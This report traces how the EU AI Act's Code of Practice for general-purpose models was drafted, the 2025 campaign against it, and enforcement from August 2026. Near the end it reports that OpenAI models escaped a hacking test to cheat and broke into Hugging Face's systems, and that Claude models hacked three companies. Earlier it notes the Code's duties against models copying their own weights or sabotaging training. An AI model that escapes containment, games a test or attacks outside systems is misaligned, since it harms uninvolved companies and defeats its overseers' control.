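The first draft called for companies to ensure independent testing before release, for example by the AI Office and other evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act itself did not provide for such audits.

According to the European Commission's second draft, providers argued that there were still few qualified evaluators, that outside tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement could turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The drafters responded by requiring outside assessment only when a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or when it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. They also emphasised that a company could disagree with its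 assessors and release the model anyway.

The third draft partly reversed this concession. In March 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation otherwise critical of the third draft, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. That month, the think tank interface (2025) called the subject "fiercely contested" and argued that strict outside assessments were vital to the Code. Under the final text, however, a company's lack of expertise no longer triggers an outside assessment by itself, so the Code is looser than the second draft on this point.

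The final requirement is also narrower in what outsiders must assess. The European Commission's third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, with model tests as only one part. Under the final Code, outsiders must test the model, but nobody independent has to judge whether the company's risk limits are sensible or its reasons for release convincing. The AI Office can judge both, but only after it receives the report.

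The exemption for safe models may also cover more models than it appears to. A company can skip outside tests for a particular risk if its new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an older "safe reference model" and there is no other reason to expect more risk. Any model released before the Code can be the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Kestrel would not qualify for cyber offence but might for biological weapons. If the older model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped.

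After the release, the company must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to Kestrel, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks; the second draft had suggested 60 days. Few respondents had objected to outside testing after release, perhaps because it cannot delay a launch.

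### Who sets the limits on risk

In the European Commission's first draft, companies had to describe a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards, and the conditions under which they would stop developing a model or delete it. But they could describe how a cost-benefit analysis might allow them to continue. The final Code does not mention that option. A company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

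However, each company decides what "acceptable" means. The second draft would have put tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, and would have had companies follow any AI Office guidance on the unacceptable level. The final Code has no common scale, so a rival could put Kestrel's abilities in its own lowest tier and release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Both companies would have set their limits in advance, but frontier-risk experts wanted more than that. A company about to exceed a limit also has a strong incentive to raise it.

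Under the final Code, a company that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It must also explain how its risk tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can compare the frameworks it receives and ask why one company tolerates more risk than another, but it needs staff with enough technical knowledge to challenge the answers.

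The drafters explained in the second draft that a fixed list of safeguards might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive", and that they preferred to judge companies by results. This is a good argument for letting a company choose its safeguards, but a less convincing one for letting it choose how much risk is acceptable, because society's tolerance for attacks on hospitals does not depend on which company built the model.

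The first draft also asked companies to state when a decision would "require authorisation" from outsiders such as the AI Office. After feedback, the drafters clarified that companies had to describe any outside involvement but were not required to seek it.

### Before release and inside the company

The deadline for reports also changed because, the drafters explained, providers worried that an early deadline might suggest they needed permission. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received each report before the decision it concerned. The second draft moved the deadline to the day of release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. Under the final Code, the AI Office sees the framework before the release but may not read about Kestrel's test results until the public can already use the model.

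The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed a mechanism in the third draft for sharing information before release and thought a more robust version would increase the chance of catching risks in time. Under the Code's deadlines, officials will often find problems too late to prevent a release, though they may still be able to limit the damage. Limiting it may be impossible if the company has released the model's weights for anyone to download.

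After feedback, the drafters also dropped a safeguard in the first draft that required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start requiring strict approval before employees could research systemic risks. Companies now have to send only their reasoning and the relevant evidence. The respondents' concern was reasonable, but the change also allows a company to send the regulator a less frank document than the one it writes for its managers.

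Frontier-risk experts also worry about how companies use unreleased models. Months before any customer sees Kestrel, employees could use it to write code or develop its successor. If a model escaped human control, it might do so inside the company. The second draft therefore required a risk assessment before a company deployed a model "internally or externally".

The final Code covers internal use less thoroughly. Its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself, so the company must still judge the risks acceptable. It must also run lighter tests during development and describe in the Model Report how it uses the model to build or supervise other models. But the full assessment, with outside evaluators, is required only before release and before some later updates, so employees could use Kestrel in April after only quick automated tests.

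The final Code omits another early warning from the first draft, which required a company to notify the AI Office if it had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. Under the final Code, a company must report serious incidents after they happen and update its Model Report when its reasons for release no longer hold. Neither duty would clearly cover an alarming result in a model the company has not yet released.

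### Protecting the weights

The first draft did not name a security standard and asked participants to suggest one. The second adopted Security Level 3 (SL3) from a scale developed by the American research organisation RAND. A company at this level should be able to stop "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors" from stealing a model's weights. The draft encouraged companies to aim for SL4 or above if they expected attacks by governments. The third draft kept SL3 as the minimum and made the higher levels goals under specified conditions.

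The final Code drops the reference to SL3 but keeps much of the standard. Each company sets its own "Security Goal", which must cover insiders and a defined group of outside attackers. That group is about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The company must also consider any other attackers it expects. Intelligence services would be an obvious example for a model like Kestrel, but the Code does not name them, so a company could argue that it need not protect against them.

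The drafters also narrowed what companies must protect. The security measures in the second draft covered unreleased "algorithmic insights" as well as weights, and the third draft added training data and code. The detailed measures in the final Code concentrate on the weights. A thief who took a company's training methods could not immediately run Kestrel, but could build a similar model much more cheaply. Unlike the second draft, the final Code does not explain its changes, so it is unclear whether companies objected or the drafters thought the wider duty went beyond Article 55, which covers the model and its physical infrastructure.

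The final list includes some dangers that ordinary cybersecurity rules would probably omit. Its definition of an insider threat covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees and spies, and companies must guard against a model copying its own weights or sabotaging another model's training. These passages clearly come from research on loss of control.

### Whistleblowers and incidents

Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own limits. Under the first draft, companies would give them reporting channels and protection. At the request of various participants, the second draft listed the main duties that larger companies already had under the EU's whistleblowing directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. The third draft replaced this list with a shorter commitment not to retaliate against workers who told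 authorities about systemic risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the protections had been "seemingly stripped back".

Whistleblower protections became weaker still in the final Code, which has no separate commitment on them. Not retaliating against whistleblowers is now one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", along with staff surveys and clear communication from managers. A company must promote such a culture but can point to other examples as evidence that it does.

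The directive still applies, but Article 87 of the Act links it to reports of infringements. An employee who believes that Kestrel is dangerous may not know whether the company has broken the law. The third draft's promise would have covered that situation more clearly. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the drafters acknowledged this weakness and blamed "the limitations of current legal protections", which a voluntary code could not have fully corrected. They recommended that the AI Office open its own channel, which would allow anonymous reports and give whistleblowers the same rights as the national channels do.

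The rules on reporting incidents became much more precise. The first two drafts set no deadlines in days, and respondents to the first had asked what counted as a serious incident and how to report one. The final Code specifies both and requires companies to keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

Near misses are the exception, since the first draft required companies to report them to the AI Office and the second only encouraged it. In the final version, companies must consider near misses in their own risk assessments and include related patterns when they report a serious incident. If Kestrel nearly enabled an attack on a power grid but a network engineer stopped it, the AI Office might not hear about it until the next Model Report. Airlines and nuclear plants learn much from near misses because serious accidents are rare, as are the harms this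 chapter is meant to prevent.

### What the public can see

The first draft would have required providers to publish their frameworks and reports, leaving out details that would increase risk or reveal important commercial secrets. Providers replied that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft therefore allowed them to publish a model card or system card instead, which many already did when they released a model.

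The final Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company can argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. But outside researchers cannot point out flaws in a test they have never seen, and the drafters thought the AI Office had far too few staff. Companies need not publish anything under this commitment for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one.

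Providers probably objected to disclosure partly because it would help their competitors. Some secrecy is justified, because the Model Report describes how a company trained its model and what it plans to do next. Secrecy is harder to justify for the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because a company can often publish the scores without revealing the questions or the training method.

### Old promises with a regulator behind them

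The largest companies were already familiar with this procedure. Anthropic had published a policy that matched safeguards to levels of dangerous capability in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. In May 2024, these and other companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The drafters named the commitments as a source for their first draft and cited them in the second to justify a rule that companies must disclose any outside input into their decisions but don't have to seek it.

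The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the third draft "largely draws on" such practices and promises. On this view, the companies had in effect written the law, and under the Code they would simply continue what they were already doing. The Code does resemble the companies' practices, particularly in the tiers, the tests for dangerous abilities and the freedom to choose one's own limits. It is less clear that the companies deserve the credit, because outside researchers had also worked on these methods and some of them helped to write the Code.

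The Code adds several things that a company's own policy need not contain:

- an unredacted copy of the framework and a detailed report for a public authority;
- four risks that the company cannot remove from its list;
- tests by independent evaluators, and free access for others after release;
- deadlines for reporting incidents;
- a yearly check of whether the company has followed its framework, with reasons for every failure.

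The yearly check is more private than in the second draft, which would have required companies to send the AI Office their assessments of the framework's adequacy within five business days. The final Code requires them to share the framework and its updates, but the Office may have to ask for the assessments.

A company that abandons a voluntary policy risks little more than bad publicity. If it has signed the Code, it also risks losing the simplest way to show that it complies with Article 55, which is binding and carries fines. The Code therefore makes the old promises easier to enforce, but breaking one is not automatically illegal, because the company could still argue that it meets Article 55 in some other way. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance either.

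Two terms in the Code's glossary largely determine how much it demands beyond existing practice. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models collectively accept as the best. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. Tests of dangerous abilities must be state of the art. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", and a measure can be appropriate if it follows best practice, although the preamble adds that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art.

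If every company relied on the same weak filter, one of them could try to defend its own as accepted practice, but it could not defend an outdated test in the same way once researchers had published a better one. Frontier-risk experts can therefore raise the standard without changing the Code, by developing better tests that its signatories must keep up with.

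## The 2025 campaign against the Code of Practice

Companies had no vote on the Code of Practice but could refuse to sign it, as Meta threatened to do in February 2025. Over the next five months, the Trump administration, several European governments and dozens of European chief executives also attacked the Code or the law behind it. Most of the European critics were worried about parts of the AI Act that had little to do with the most capable models. The duties for general-purpose models still began on time, and most leading Western developers signed at least the Safety and Security chapter.

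### Meta, Google and the US government

The public complaints started with the second draft. In early January, eight digital-sector lobby groups told the Commission that the Code would impose "additional requirements of a political or legislative nature" that were not in the Act, according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. On 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, told a Brussels audience that the draft went beyond the Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable". Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, reported that Meta would not sign the Code as it stood. Kaplan also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", which included Meta's Llama.

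Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" a few days later. He was more specific than Kaplan, objecting to requirements on copyright and third-party testing of models, but said it was "too soon to tell" whether Google would sign (Haeck, 2025, *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says*).

The Safety and Security chapter covers outside testing, one of the duties frontier-risk experts cared about most. Walker's criticism had no visible effect on this requirement at first. A month later, the drafters made outside assessment harder to avoid in the third draft than it had been in December.

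Both executives spoke shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance warned that "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies" would be a "terrible mistake", Fortune reported. Kaplan had already said that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood "what we experience".

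In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing against adopting the Code as it then stood. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported the letter for Bloomberg in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received it. The letter is not public. One person familiar with it told Bloomberg that the administration found the Code too burdensome, had concerns about the whole Act and had offered to send its technology experts to explain.

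Without the text of the letter, we cannot tell how much of it was about safety tests and how much was about copyright. Judging by Kaplan's remarks, Meta had probably complained to the administration, but nobody has shown that Meta influenced the letter. More broadly, the administration objected that EU technology rules treated American firms unfairly, and President Trump had called the rules "a form of taxation".

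Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, told Fortune in March that it would be "very naive" to expect a weaker Code to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough".

The Code then missed its deadline of 2 May, officially because participants had asked for longer consultations. Caroli and Uuk (2025) attribute the delay partly to criticism from US companies and the US government. The two explanations are compatible, since the companies may have been among the participants who asked for more time. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, Kroet (2025) quotes an AI Office official who described US companies as "very proactive" and saw no change in their attitude since Trump took office.

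### Calls to stop the clock

By June, the debate had moved from the Code to the Act itself. Poland, which chaired the Council, was due at a ministers' meeting on 6 June to propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for delaying the Act, according to Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, which strongly supported the idea. Later that month, Ulf Kristersson of Sweden became the first EU head of government to call for a pause. VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* quotes him telling the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" to bring the Act into force without common standards. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise the matter with other EU leaders that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

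Stieffatre reported that the idea was also gaining support in the Czech Republic and Germany. Spain, which had negotiated the Act for the Council, was less keen. Its digital minister, Óscar López, told reporters that the aim was not to stop the clocks but to synchronise them, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Kristersson's argument was reasonable for the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply with them were far behind schedule. But providers of general-purpose models could use the Code for this purpose, so missing standards were a weak reason to postpone their duties. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, did not make this distinction. Reuters' *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) quotes its demand for a pause "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or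 delayed".

Start-ups and investors published their own letter at the end of June. One signatory, Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, told Sifted that the Act would be "an anchor weighing down AI startups".

The best-known appeal came on 3 July, when the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported that 46 companies and associations backed it, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. They wanted to delay both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due on 2 August 2025.

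The chief executives complained that EU rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and that the Code had still not appeared. They did not mention model evaluations, security or any other duty in Article 55. Most of them ran companies that use AI rather than develop large models. The exceptions included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators.

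Several model developers, including Google, wanted a grace period for complying with the Code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, explains why. The Act's timetable should have given companies three months between the finished Code and the start of their duties, but the Code's delay had used up most of that time.

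The same paper recommended raising the compute threshold for the systemic-risk tier to 10^26 FLOP before August. The safety drafters also wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or otherwise narrow the tier, so frontier-risk experts could hardly dismiss the recommendation as an attempt to escape regulation.

### Which rules the critics objected to

Few of the objections concerned the Safety and Security chapter in particular:

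| Objection | Who made it | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models | Google | Safety and Security chapter |
| Slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets | Google | The Code and the Act, without naming a chapter |
| Copyright rules too strict | Google, xAI | Copyright chapter |
| Copyright rules too weak | Publishers, journalists, film and music companies | Copyright chapter |
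| Duties that go beyond the Act | Meta, Google, digital lobby groups | The Code as a whole |
| Hurdles for open-source models | Meta | The Code as a whole |
| Missing technical standards | Sweden's prime minister, CCIA Europe | Mainly the high-risk rules |
| Cost, complexity and late guidance | European chief executives | The Act as a whole |
| Unfairness to American firms | Trump administration | EU technology rules in general |

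Critics of the third draft raised conflicting objections on copyright. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) called the draft unnecessarily restrictive. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that a coalition of rights holders thought it would not make AI companies respect EU copyright law.

Google's worry about trade secrets probably included the safety chapter, since companies would have to send the AI Office detailed reports on their models and plans. The drafters had already reduced what companies must publish, so the remaining risk was mainly that officials would leak or mishandle the reports. EU law obliges the Commission to keep such information confidential, but companies have to trust it to do so.

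### Scientists, MEPs and campaigners respond

On 25 June, more than 40 scientists and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in defence of the Code. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who like Hinton has a Nobel prize, and Stuart Russell. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* lists their three requests:

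- mandatory outside testing of models with systemic risk;
- regular reviews of the Code, with a faster procedure for urgent threats;
- 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Office as a whole.

The signatories argued that the Code would burden only 5 to 15 companies and that much of it matched what those companies already did. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their warning that large developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". The two arguments are in tension unless the companies had been abandoning practices that the Code would make them resume.

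About two weeks later, the nine safety drafters gave the same figures for the companies affected and the safety unit's staff in their own statement. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates. The letter's organisers and the drafters had probably been talking to each other, or to the same people. The public record does not show who suggested these figures first.

Other supporters of the Code answered the economic argument. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that a common standard of reasonable care would make the risks of general-purpose models insurable, and that European firms were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not trust it. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI and a signatory of the June letter, compared developers who object to rules with a carmaker that says it cannot build a car with brakes, according to ALLAI's *Open Letter*.

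On 9 July, 52 organisations, academics and other experts used EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) to oppose any delay. They were mainly defending fundamental rights and consumer protection, and were already worried that the Commission would reopen the Act in its coming "simplification" package. As in March, people concerned with extreme risks and those concerned with rights wanted the same decision from the Commission.

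### The Commission refuses a pause

Regnier answered for the European Commission on 4 July, the day after the chief executives' letter. In the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he ruled out stopping the clock, a grace period or a pause. He said that the Parliament and the Council had written the dates into the law and that the Commission's job was to enforce it.

This argument was strong because postponing the duties that began on 2 August would have required the Parliament and the Council to pass an amendment within four weeks. The Commission had more time to change the high-risk rules, which were not due to apply for another year.

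Regnier was more flexible about the Code, saying the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would have to start following it and was considering the end of 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had also left open the possibility of postponing parts of the Act. According to Heise, she planned to decide by the end of August and would consider a delay only if the Code was not ready in time.

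The Commission released the Code on 10 July, which removed that reason for a delay. No evidence has emerged that the scientists' letter affected the decision. Regnier's reasons were legal and would have applied without the letter, though it may have reassured officials that a refusal would have respectable support.

According to IAPP, Benifei, Axel Voss and three other MEPs alleged that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed from the final text at the last minute, and that the rules on assessing and reducing risk had become weaker. Benifei still wanted companies to sign, telling them they had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code". The Commission and the AI Board confirmed by 1 August that the Code was adequate.

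### The guidelines of 18 July

A week after the Code came out, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They explain which models and companies the rules cover and what a company gains by signing the Code.

The Commission would focus on checking whether signatories followed the Code, and might reduce fines for those that had kept their commitments. A company that did not sign would have to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfied the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It could expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office would know less about how the company worked.

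Refusing to sign was therefore legal but inconvenient. According to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation overstates the pressure, since a regulator needs some way to check companies that choose their own methods. But the law firm Orrick pointed out in *EU Commission* (2025) that the Commission had not specified the legal basis for expecting non-signatories to report their measures without a formal request.

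Industry's narrower requests had mixed results in the guidelines. The Commission raised its proposed threshold for counting a model as general-purpose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit researchers. It left the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which guidelines cannot change. Industry had also asked it to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the Commission agreed only for publicly accessible data. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

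The Commission gave companies some practical leniency. It invited those that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. It also promised to take into account that there were still few established outside evaluators and that their methods might be inconsistent. This partly addressed Google's objection to outside testing, but the requirement remained.

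### Who signed and why

On 10 July, a week after its chief executive had asked for a two-year delay, Mistral announced that it would sign. It called the rules "manageable", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, which observed that this made it much harder for larger companies to resist. A company with OpenAI's resources could not easily call the code unworkable when a much smaller European rival was prepared to follow it.

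OpenAI also agreed to sign that month. It saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic and Microsoft signed too. The safety chapter resembled policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had, so it required less new work from them than from a developer without such policies.

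Google did not announce until 30 July that it would adhere to the Code. Walker acknowledged that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals but still thought the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". His main concerns were departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. He no longer singled out third-party testing.

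Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July, the day the guidelines came out. Kaplan wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan also cited the European chief executives' concerns, although Mistral had already decided to sign.

Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. His February complaint about open-source models may explain part of the decision, because a company that lets anyone download a model cannot withdraw it or monitor its users in the way the Code expects. But Meta's open models would still have to comply with Article 55. Refusing also had few immediate consequences, because Meta had until August 2027 to bring models it had already released, such as Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance.

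Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules overreach. In May, the AI Office official who spoke to Kroet had said that signing only part of the Code was not yet an option. The July guidelines allowed a company to opt out of a chapter and lose the benefits of signing only for the duties that chapter covers. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

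xAI's choice is good evidence that at least one leading developer found the frontier-risk experts' chapter easier to accept than the rest of the code. xAI may not be typical, since Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but Google was also still complaining about copyright when it signed the code.

Euronews reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI:

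| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Large American developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other signatories of the whole Code | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

Meta had still not signed, nor had Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of the smaller signatories have probably never trained a model above the compute threshold, so for the safety chapter it matters more which of the largest developers signed than how many companies did. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, which gives them a continuing chance to influence how officials interpret it.

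### What the campaign obtained

The campaign won little time. The Code came out 69 days late, but the duties still began on schedule. The delay mostly hurt the companies, which had to prepare for the duties without the finished Code, and it then gave them their best argument for a pause.

Legislators had already written the year without enforcement into the Act, so it was not a concession either. A Commission spokesperson reminded Reuters of this in the same week as the chief executives' letter. The Commission's promises of leniency were new, but they gave up little because it had no power to impose fines during that year.

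Companies did obtain softer wording, though probably more through their comments to the drafters than through the public campaign. By December 2024, before Kaplan and Walker spoke out, the drafters had already weakened the rules on outside testing and publication, citing providers' feedback as one reason. Several further changes, including looser security requirements and weaker whistleblower protections, first appeared in the final Code, after the US letter and the calls for a pause. The drafters did not explain these changes, and no published request matches them closely enough to show who was responsible.

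Denmark, which took over the Council presidency in July 2025, and the Czech Republic continued to support pausing parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe. The debate over a pause centred on the duties for high-risk AI systems. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it postponed those duties but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

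## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after a year without enforcement. By 6 December, it had sent questions to more than 30 companies but had announced no formal proceedings or fines. The most likely first cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests that summer.

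### The Commission's powers

Article 88, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* page reproduces, gives the Commission alone the power to enforce these rules. It must entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act. Four other articles contain the main powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
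|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | Must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Must consult the AI Board first |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Must hear the provider first |

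The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, as the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. €15 million is therefore the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending it a request for information. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for its answers even if its lawyers supply them.

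The AI Office can test a model for compliance only if the information it has obtained is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also test a model in the systemic-risk tier to investigate a risk, regardless of what documents it already has.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules dated 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission demand a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. The Commission can ask for all the access the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Without those logs, the company would find it harder to prepare a model for the same tests.

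When choosing outside testers, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with model providers in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best candidates, because much of the experience of testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that make them.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the Commission's file. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement.

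The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

### Questions to more than 30 companies

Before August, officials depended on the companies' goodwill. In spring 2026, after news of the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, The Decoder reported that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about access but was finding it harder to cooperate with Anthropic. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

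The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In its requests, the Office assumed that providers had used the year to check whether the rules covered them, draft their documentation, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions about Article 55.

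More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Only 22 companies had signed all or part of the Code by early September, so the AI Office's scrutiny extended to at least nine companies that had not signed.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. Five days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Frontier-risk experts had worked to include these subjects in the Code, but after the summer's break-ins, any regulator would probably have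 asked about them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in the Bot Mutiny blog post *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether these were the August requests or separate ones sent in the autumn.

In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, summarises the questions as a Commission spokesperson described them:

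- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

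### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. Two models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. Stan (2026) writes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did this to cheat on the test, and calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

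Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission before they told the public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The incidents combined cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. Critics had often called loss of control speculative. The incidents made it much easier for officials to justify questions about containment, but they happened at a stage of the model lifecycle that the Act covers poorly.

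### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Article 3 definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption puts such tests beyond the AI Office's reach.

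The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the *development*, release or use of their models. One of the Act's recitals also mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development. These references would be hard to explain if everything before release were exempt.

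A narrower reading gives both provisions some effect. On this reading, a company that releases a model must have dealt with the risks of developing it, but a model that never reaches the market is exempt, however much damage it does. Legislators probably wanted to protect ordinary research, and in 2023 few of them would have expected a test to harm an unrelated company.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, even if it leads to an attack on a real company.

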